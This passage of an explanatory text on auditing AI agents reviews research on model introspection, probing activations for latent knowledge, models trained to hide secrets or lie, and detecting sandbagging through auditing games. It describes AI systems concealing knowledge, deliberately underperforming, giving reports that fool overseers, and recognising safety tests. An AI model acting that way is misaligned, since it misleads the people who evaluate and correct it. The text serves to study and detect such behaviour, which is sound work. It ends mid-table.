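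Song and colleagues, whose paper includes the thermometer example, repeated this test with four newer models at 21 temperatures. They also varied the request, asking for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always said their temperature was high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. The researchers then asked models to judge the temperature used for one another's sentences. A model judged its own temperature no better than another model did, and neither did better than chance.

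Under one proposed definition, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Sampling temperature is a hard test case under any definition, because the software normally applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. The setting may therefore leave no trace inside the network except through the words already chosen. A model's failure to report its temperature is thus weak evidence about whether it can report states that the network does contain.

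An observer who can run a copy of the pump agent on a simulated leak can see which valve it closes, and so doesn't need the agent's own prediction. Binder and colleagues concede that the same is true of their tasks, since running the model on the prompt gives the answer.

### Adding a concept and asking about it

Researchers with white-box access can set an internal state themselves and see whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, using a method called concept injection:

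1. Record the model's activations on text that involves a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtract its activations on comparison text. The difference, v, represents the concept.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. While the model processes the question, add a multiple of v to its activations h at one layer, so that they become h + αv.
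4. Compare its answers with those from trials where nothing was added.

At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it about 20% of the time. Other models did so less often.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate. The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This influence must be internal, which rules out a model that infers its state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own before describing it.

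The last condition is the hardest to test. If researchers inject the concept of love into a model, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the injection made it more likely to say "love". Asking whether it notices an unusual thought helps, because the injected concept doesn't directly make it more likely to say "yes". Lindsey regards the resulting evidence as indirect and doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

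Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the questions an incident investigator might ask. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When they also added the "bread" concept to the activations that came before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its claim about what it had meant to say therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text. But the model hadn't chosen the word in either case, so a pump agent's statement that it meant to close valve B could draw on its internal states and still be false.

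### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. They left incoherent replies out of the rates:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection (best layer) | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept (best layer) | 13.9% | 12.9% |
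| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

With so few control trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama, which is still well below the detection rates.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses weren't related to the injected concept, as they should have been if it had partial access to that concept. A model could also name the concept correctly without such access, because adding a concept to its activations makes it more likely to talk about that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then name a concept by other means.

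The control questions show that this kind of test needs care, because an injection can also make a model affirm false claims. At one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen said after an injection that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. It reported its own injections clearly more often than it made any of these false claims at only some layers, and the evidence for detection comes from those layers.

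*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how detection works, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance. They suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "no" by default. Naming the concept relies mostly on separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion.

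Before the training that turned it into an assistant, Gemma couldn't detect injections. It reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

The paper also finds that training a model to refuse requests makes it less likely to report an injection. Removing the internal direction associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate at one injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Before the removal, Gemma said "no" in 89% of trials with an injection and in all trials without one, so its denials were almost worthless as evidence. Afterwards, it said "no" in 36% of trials with an injection and 93% of trials without one. An auditor should therefore be slow to conclude from a model's denial that there was nothing to report.

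Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tested whether models can use such access to control their internal states when nothing in the text tells them what to aim for. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. The researchers calculated the score from the model's activations, for example from how positive the sentiment they represented was, but didn't tell it how. The effects were small and inconsistent across four open models. In one set of tests, measured positivity rose even when the scores were random.

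### A shared cause for the choice and the report

An agent that explains why it closed valve A may give the right reason even if that reason played no part in producing the explanation. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau propose looking for computation that the choice and the report share.

Researchers trained a Qwen model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character might choose between washing machines according to hidden weights on noise, price and three other attributes. The researchers drew the weights at random so that the model couldn't guess them from common sense, and they showed it only which machine the character preferred. In separate sessions, they asked the model to state the weights. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the weights it stated and those that best explained its own choices.

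The model was not trained to report anything. Partway through training, its choices already matched the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

To find out what had changed, the researchers added small sets of weights to the early and late versions and trained them on new characters. For each set, they estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. Across 32 matched pairs, the average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

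They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount of behaviour. In the unfaithful models, the parts that mattered most for choosing were in later layers than those that mattered most for reporting, so the preferences may have been stored too late in the network for the reporting mechanism to use them.

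This method doesn't require an observer to understand the report or know whether it is true. But the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet sort individual models reliably. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as good evidence that a model reports faithfully, and low similarity as only weak evidence that it doesn't. A faithful model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", their term for a model that gives the right answer through an unrelated process. They tested only simple preferences with five weights, which are much easier to isolate than the reasons behind most of an agent's actions.

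### Training models to report their internal workings

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, October 2026) avoids disputes about introspection by studying internal states that an outsider can check. Proprioception is a person's sense of where the parts of their body are. The nearest equivalent in Geiping's models is knowing which of the network's "experts" handled a particular word. Experts are sub-networks that each process only some of the text.

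He trained several small models to answer such questions, along with others about the probabilities they had given to possible next words. Training kept changing each model's internal state, so the correct answers had to come from its current state at each step. The models learned most of the tasks, including routing questions in networks with up to 256 experts per layer, where a random guess would almost always be wrong. They couldn't learn to report how much of the total weight the leading expert had received.

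Some of the remaining errors occurred when two experts were nearly tied. Tiny rounding differences can then change which of them handles a word, even if the text stays the same. In those cases the trained model usually named one of the two, but could only guess which one handled the word.

None of these questions is about what a model can do or what an action would cause. One is about the model's uncertainty over its next word, but a model can be sure of that word and still be wrong about a valve. The results show that developers can train models to report internal states when the developers have the correct answers. To train the pump agent to report its predictions this way, they would first need an independent way to read those predictions from its activations.

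### Reports about future actions and their outcomes

"If I close valve A, there is a 0.7 chance that the leak will stop" is a statement about the plant. The agent might have privileged access to its own prediction of 0.7, but not to the valve. A report can therefore come directly from the agent's internal states and still be wrong. The misinformed agent that gives valve B a 0.9 chance may be reporting its own prediction accurately. Conversely, another agent might state an accurate figure from a manual while acting on a different prediction.

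The agent's success at a job depends on both its abilities and the plant, so privileged access to its own states could help it predict whether it will succeed, but few experiments have tested this. Binder and colleagues discuss research in which a model predicts whether it will answer a factual question correctly. One earlier study they cite compared models' predictions of their own success with their predictions of each other's, and found mixed but generally positive results for models at about the level of GPT-3. Audits of agents' success predictions have mostly compared the predictions with results, which doesn't show whether an outsider could have predicted just as well.

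An auditor could adapt the cross-prediction test to check whether an agent's forecasts draw on its own internal states. Suppose two maintenance agents each succeed at about half their jobs, but one is good with valves and the other with controllers. The auditor trains both on the first agent's record, then asks both to predict the first agent's success on new jobs. If the first agent's forecasts have an AUROC of 0.80 and the second's have 0.78, an outsider can predict the first agent almost as well as it predicts itself. If the figures are 0.80 and 0.65, and the gap persists when the agents switch roles, privileged access becomes a more plausible explanation. The auditor should also get forecasts from a nearly identical agent, to check whether similarity alone explains the gap. Forecasts should also be compared across repeated attempts at the same job, where knowing which jobs are hard doesn't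 help.

The existing results give little reason to expect a large advantage on long jobs. If models predict themselves by simulating a reply internally, and this already fails for a film review, it is unlikely to work for a repair that takes dozens of tool calls and depends on how the pump responds. An agent could write out a plan for the repair before giving its forecast, but another model could then read the plan and forecast from it too.

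An investigator may find it more useful to ask whether the agent's stated 0.7 comes from the same computation that led it to close valve A. Atkinson and colleagues' method suggests how someone with white-box access could check this, although they tested it on preferences rather than predictions. The investigator would also need the model that was running at the time. If the provider has since updated it, the investigator is asking a different model to interpret the original agent's log, and any privileged access the original had is lost.

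## Reading outcome predictions from internal states

An observer with white-box access could try to read the pump agent's prediction for valve A directly from its activations instead of relying on its report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why this is hard even for someone who can inspect the whole network. In it, "latent knowledge" means what a model knows but doesn't necessarily state.

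### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

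Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of the diamond. The predicted footage would look fine, so people would approve the plan. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have taken the fake or the screen into account. The observer wants to extract this information by asking whether the diamond will still be there.

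The same problem arises at the pump if the operator judges plans by the pressure gauge. Suppose closing a small valve next to the gauge traps the pressure inside it, so the gauge keeps showing a normal reading while the leak continues. An agent that searches for plans with good predicted readings may well find the plan of closing that valve.

To get an answer, developers could add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to know what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would give the same answers in this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's own representation of where the diamond is into human terms. A human simulator uses the actions and the predicted footage to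 work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief swaps in a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, because people can't label the third correctly. Both reporters answer those cases perfectly, so they have the same training loss. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them.

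Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of this kind only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong and the model knows it is wrong. They think the last condition is most likely to hold when the model correctly predicts an event's visible effects but denies the event. For example, a pump agent might correctly forecast a frozen gauge but report that the leak will stop.

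### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in every case they can think of, so they reject a proposal if they find one coherent case in which it fails. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer might consider only flaws 12, 17 and 90, and conclude that nothing is wrong. The direct translator answers correctly in this case, but a reporter that simulates the observer does not.

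The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. It answers every training question as well as the translator does, but it would miss tampering that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows. A system more capable than its operators might find such a fact.

Another proposal uses the order of the predictor's computation, in which the predicted footage comes last. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator needs the finished footage. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that rely on late steps of the computation.

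This fails if a thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is disabled, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides. The penalty then favours a dishonest reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, because that reporter can answer earlier than the translator.

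ARC later ran a prize for further ideas. *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the simulator answers "yes" for both a real diamond and a perfect fake. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the footage. Its answers would then vary without revealing where the diamond is.

These counterexamples show that good performance in training doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training would produce a simulator instead. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two training would produce.

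### From activations to a probability

A probe is a small model that reads one piece of information from a larger model's activations. An observer could build one for valve A as follows:

1. Run the agent on many simulated leaks and record its activations h at one layer just before it acts.
2. Label each leak 1 if closing valve A would stop it and 0 if not. In a simulator, the observer can find this out whatever the agent chose.
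3. Find weights θ and a constant b so that p = σ(θ·h + b) predicts the labels well. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. Apply the probe to activations from new leaks and read p as a probability.

The observer can train another probe for valve B, even if the agent never closes it. This is a large advantage over checking forecasts against results on a working plant.

The difficulty is that the labels describe the pump rather than the agent's expectations. In an earlier example, valve A stopped 90% of leaks when the seal was new and 50% when it was worn. Suppose the agent has read about the seal in a log, so its activations contain a feature s that is 1 for a new seal and 0 for a worn one. The probe can learn p = σ(2.2s), which gives 0.9 and 0.5. These forecasts are correct, but the probe computes them from the state of the seal, and the agent may never have made any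 prediction about valve A.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates a related problem with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. By reversing the uncle's advice, the investor makes accurate forecasts that depend entirely on the uncle but contradict what the uncle believes. Similarly, if the pump agent wrongly expects new seals to make valve A fail, a probe trained on actual results will reverse the agent's prediction. The observer could instead take the training labels from the agent's either-or choices, but the probe would then depend on the assumptions behind that method.

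Levinstein and Herrmann also tested whether probes that seem to detect truth actually do. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, an open language model, as it read true and false statements on several topics. At the last layer, a probe trained on other topics correctly classified 83% of statements about science. When the researchers negated such statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53%.

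The probes had apparently learned a property that matched truth only in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". Levinstein and Herrmann list other possibilities, including "true and commonly believed". More varied training data can rule out some of them, but people can only supply labels they are sure of. At the pump, a probe trained on leaks that operators fully understand might therefore predict whether the gauge will look normal, as the human simulator does, even though the probe is a much smaller model.

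### Consistency in place of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for something in the activations that has the logical properties of truth. It was influential, but later work has shown serious problems with it.

The researchers wrote each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the activations for both versions and subtracted the average of each group, so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word came last. Let p⁺ be the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ its probability for the "No" version. Training then minimises the average of

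[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 for everything, which would be consistent but useless. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, adjusted to remove a bias toward one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones. For UnifiedQA, the model this affected most, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find information the model wasn't using in its answers.

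However, Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the loss pushes the probe toward extreme probabilities. If the agent gives valve A a 0.7 chance, a probe that reports 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.09. Reporting 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the loss to 0.0001. At best, CCS could show that the agent expects valve A to work, but not how strongly.

They also tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations. The probes achieved low losses but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Accuracy can't fall below 50%, because the method doesn't show which end of the scale means "true" and the researchers choose the more accurate reading afterwards. Most probes had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one, although only about half of the statements without a negation were true.

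Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this weakness is general. A probe can track any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the leak happened on a Tuesday, by giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for Tuesdays and the reverse for other days. The probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so the researchers also ran experiments.

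Researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest, then trained CCS probes to detect whether each review was positive. Accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word every time. In a more realistic version, the text said what a character named Alice thought of the review, and the probes mostly learned her opinion. When the text only implied her opinion, nearly half of the CCS probes still learned it in the cases where it applied.

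Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a simulated character. A maintenance agent's instructions may well include an operator's opinion about valve B. A probe could read that opinion perfectly even if the agent disagrees with it.

### Information the agent uses

Even if the activations contain a correct prediction, the agent may not act on it. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the system must use the pattern to do its task, and the pattern must be able to be wrong. For the pump agent, the last condition means that a false manual should be able to produce a pattern for "closing valve B will stop the leak", even though closing it never does.

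Probes test the first condition. To test the second, an observer can change the pattern and see whether the agent's choice changes. Suppose a probe for "closing valve A will stop the leak" reads 0.7. Let z be the value of θ·h + b, which is 0.85 here. A reading of 0.2 corresponds to z′ = −1.39. The observer replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + (z′ − z) θ / ‖θ‖²,

which makes the probe read 0.2 while changing h as little as possible. The agent then continues from the altered state. If it uses this prediction, it should now call the engineer, whose chance of success is still 0.5. If it closes valve A anyway, the probe may have found information that plays no part in the choice, or the agent may have a second copy of the prediction elsewhere.

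A change of choice isn't conclusive either. The intervention might have made valve A less attractive without affecting what the agent expects it to do. The observer can separate these explanations by reversing the goal. In a training drill, say, the agent has to choose between valve A and the engineer so as to keep the leak going:

| Goal | Choice before the change | After, if it lowered the prediction | After, if it made valve A unattractive |
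|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the leak | Valve A | Engineer | Engineer |
| Keep the leak going | Engineer | Valve A | Engineer |

The size of the change matters too. An agent that compares probabilities should still close valve A when the reading is 0.6 and switch only when it drops below 0.5. The observer should also try random changes of the same size, because large changes can have unrelated side effects, as they did in the concept-injection experiments.

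### Knowledge a model was trained to withhold

Testing these methods requires models whose hidden knowledge the researchers already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Another follows an encoded instruction without revealing it. The third learned the user's gender from training examples and fits its advice to it, but denies knowing it. Separate tests confirmed that the models used their secrets.

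A smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret. Black-box methods, such as starting the model's reply with "My secret is:" and letting it continue, helped the most. With them, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender over 90% of the time. White-box methods also helped with those two secrets, but less. For the secret word, nearly every method failed when the auditor asked the model directly.

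The white-box methods had trouble because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, which then doesn't appear in its activations. The secret can appear when the model is using it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model that gave hints about the word "smile" without ever saying it. When the model's final output step was applied to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, "smile" became a likely word at around layers 30 to 37. An investigator should therefore examine the pump agent's activations from when it chose a valve, rather than from a later interview in which it denies having known about the leak.

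Training a secret into a model can also make the secret unusually easy to find. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues got unrealistically good white-box results for the secret word because their narrow training data had left traces in the activations. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. They still warn that secrets that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

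### Models that describe activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is usually a further-trained copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains some placeholder words followed by a question, such as whether a review is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same size:

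h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

The training data had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had been following. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after those that produced the activations. None of the examples came from models with trained-in secrets.

The oracles still found some of the secrets in Cywiński and colleagues' models. They named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They also matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of the three kinds of secret. Each secret took only one question, though the researchers had written two versions of it and kept the one that worked better in validation.

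*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, so even a correct answer can be the oracle's own inference. If the text says that the pump has a new seal, an oracle could work out that valve A will probably succeed. The secret word is a better test because it appears nowhere in the text, so it has to come from what the model learned in training.

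A wrong or missing answer is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes information present in the activations from information an oracle can put into words. If an oracle reports no prediction for valve A, the activations may still contain one that the oracle can't put into words.

Methods that use activations can also fail on a model trained to lie. For *Did you lie?*, researchers trained 13 models to lie and looked for evidence in their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. When a prompt told the model to lie, lie detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie.

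### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs neither labels nor a second model. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation h at word t would affect the final layer at that word and every later word t′. They average this over a thousand texts:

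J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging over those contexts picks out concepts the model is disposed to write about, even if it never does so in the current text.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. Other lists showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or suspected that some search results contained planted instructions.

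Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these representations by suppressing them. The model could still write fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" showed that the model had recognised the test, and removing those representations could reveal harmful behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the internal state changed what the model did.

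The lists would be a crude way to read a forecast, though. Each entry is a single unit of the model's vocabulary, often a whole word, and the lists are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network. If "leak" and "stops" were near the top while the pump agent was deciding, an observer still wouldn't know which valve they referred to, or whether the agent gave the leak a 0.7 or a 0.9 chance of stopping. The researchers can also swap two words' contributions to an activation and leave the rest unchanged. Swapping "stops" and "continues" while the agent considers valve A would be one way to test whether the agent uses such a prediction.

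### Predictions about the agent's own actions

ARC's vault example involves this kind of prediction, but it is a thought experiment. Burns and colleagues asked models about reviews, facts and how stories continue. The models in the secrets experiments hid words, instructions and facts about users, and the oracles' other main tests covered biographical facts and traits such as a tendency to give risky financial advice. Gurnee and colleagues' result about "fake" and "fictional" comes closest because it connects an internal state to the model's behaviour, but that state concerns the model's situation, not the outcomes of its actions. None of these results shows that an observer can read an agent's forecast for each of its options.

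The secrets experiments suggest how to test this. Developers could train two copies of the pump agent on different maintenance records, mixed with plenty of unrelated material, so that one copy gives valve A a 0.7 chance and the other 0.2. They could use either-or choices to confirm that the copies act on these figures. Both copies would then get the same description of a leak, so only their predictions would differ. An oracle that answers 0.7 for both must be relying on the description or its own reasoning.

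If the method passed, an investigator could apply it to a past decision without asking the agent anything. A language model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, apart from small rounding differences. With the original weights and a complete transcript, including any hidden reasoning and tool results, the investigator could therefore recompute the activations at the moment the agent closed valve B.

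Even then, the activations may contain no prediction for valve A. The agent may have learned from a manual that valve A usually works but not retrieved this while choosing, much as the secret-keeping models could refuse a question without retrieving the secret. The investigator could add a sentence about valve A to the transcript and read the activations again. But that would show what the agent could predict once someone mentions the valve, which may differ from what it expected when it acted.

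## Agents that hide what they know or can do

Suppose the auditor asks the pump agent for the code to the locked cabinet, and it says it doesn't know. That answer settles the matter if agents always answer honestly, but some may hide what they know. Suppose (with invented numbers) that half of all such agents know the code, and one in five of those would hide it. Out of 100 agents, 50 would truthfully say they don't know the code and 10 would falsely say so, so an agent that denies knowing the code has a 1 in 6 chance of knowing it. If every agent that knew the code would hide it, all 100 would deny knowing it, and the auditor would learn nothing from the answer.

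Poor performance is not good evidence that an agent lacks an ability if the agent may be hiding it. Repeating a test can reveal even a slight ability in an honest agent, but not in one that fails on purpose every time.

### Inability, weak elicitation and sandbagging

An agent may score badly because it is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability) or because it lacks the ability. The cause may also be weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluator gave the agent confusing instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

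Changing the test can help separate these explanations. Suppose the pump agent frees the handle in 4 of 10 trials. If clearer instructions raise this to 8, the first instructions probably kept it from showing its full ability. Suppose the auditor then announces that any agent that succeeds more than five times will lose permission to touch the valves, and the score drops back to 4. If the drop persists over further trials, the agent is probably sandbagging. If the score stays at 4 whatever the auditor changes, the agent may be unable to do better, or it may be consistently hiding its ability.

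*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind, because sandbagging means performing below one's ability, which the evaluator may not know. Models answer data-analysis questions under ordinary conditions and again after learning that high scorers will have some of their abilities removed. The researchers count only questions that the same model got right under ordinary conditions. This shows whether a model would sandbag if it had a reason to, not whether it did so in some other test. Anyone who uses this design should run the ordinary condition twice, because an agent that solves each question 70% of the time will miss about 30% of its earlier successes by chance when it tries them again.

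A score well below chance can also be a sign that an agent is hiding what it knows. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from clinical tests for faked impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, an agent that guesses will get about 25 right and has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. An agent that scores 10 almost certainly has information about the right answers. It may still be sincere, because an agent that had learned to read a gauge backwards would also score below chance on questions about the gauge.

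When researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one of these models, Llama-3-8B, chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. An evaluator could look for such patterns, but according to the paper, a sophisticated model might imitate both an honest model's accuracy and its spread of answers.

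### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find sandbagging models while another team tried to prevent this. The other team supplied five language models, two of which underperformed on at least one test and three of which were benign. The researchers could restore the two models' full performance, so they knew the models had the ability.

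The auditors, a team of three or four people, received the models' weights and test results, along with a weaker model that they knew to be benign. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, cybersecurity challenges and tic-tac-toe. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the models. In the second, they had 80 person-hours and could. To win, they had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, and support each accusation with clear evidence. Their probabilities were:

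| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on the cybersecurity test | 93% | 49% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase they wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Most of the auditors' figures lie just beyond the thresholds for winning, and Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated them to improve their chances. A proper scoring rule would have removed that incentive.

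Black-box methods led to most of the auditors' wrong judgments. An AI tool that read Baobab's answers noted that its science score was almost exactly half, at 49.9%, and suggested that the model might be aiming for a middling result. The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, because its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. They became suspicious of Yew because it did worse than they expected for a model of its apparent size, but Yew was a copy of the weak comparison model with extra layers that did nothing.

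They also tried many different instructions, hoping that sandbagging models would improve more than benign ones, but some benign models improved more than Cedar did. Asking the models about themselves didn't work either, because the sandbagging models incriminated themselves no more often than the benign ones.

A later experiment in *Did you lie?* shows that a confession would have been weak evidence anyway, because some ordinary models falsely confess to sandbagging. On 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model from which both Cedar and Oak derive, falsely confessed on 3, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 6. Three other ordinary models answered all 11 correctly, so an auditor would need to know how readily a particular kind of model confesses before relying on its confession.

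Probes trained to detect deception were arguably the best method in the first phase. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But they responded to Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives and failed to detect Oak's sandbagging. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to override the other evidence.

### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the auditors trained models on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, then tested them again. One example should contain too little information to teach a difficult skill, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had it. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so the auditors raised their estimate from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's cybersecurity test, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

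This training fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models, but it also raised the scores of some benign ones. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the weak comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models improved to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could learn to win from a single demonstration by repeating its moves. Even Oak's improvement didn't show how much it had been hiding, since its full performance before the training was only 13 points above the score it had shown.

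Training on a different task helped much less. Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, did improve on several tests after seeing a solution to one of them, but Oak gained almost nothing on the cybersecurity test from training on other tasks. So an evaluator who has no correct solution to demonstrate, as may happen with open-ended research, can't assume that training on easier tasks will reveal a hidden ability.

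Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging instead of relying on detection. That suits an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do if it tried. It is less useful to an investigator, because training changes the model, and a higher score afterward doesn't show that the original was holding back on purpose.

The game is also a small sample, with one team of auditors and two sandbagging models made from the same original model. Those models may not have known that they were underperforming. A model that decided to sandbag through its own reasoning might leave traces of that reasoning that auditors could find, or it might resist the training that worked here.

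### How often a flagged model is benign

The share of accusations that are false depends on both the quality of the test and how common sandbagging is. Consider a hypothetical developer who audits 1,000 models, 50 of which sandbag, using a test that flags 80% of sandbagging models and 10% of benign ones. The test flags 40 sandbagging models and 95 benign ones, so about 70% of the flagged models are benign.

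In general, if a share b of models sandbag, and the test flags a share d of those and a share f of the benign ones, the benign share of flagged models is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db].

With the same invented error rates, this gives:

| Share of models that sandbag | Share of flagged models that are benign |
|---|---|
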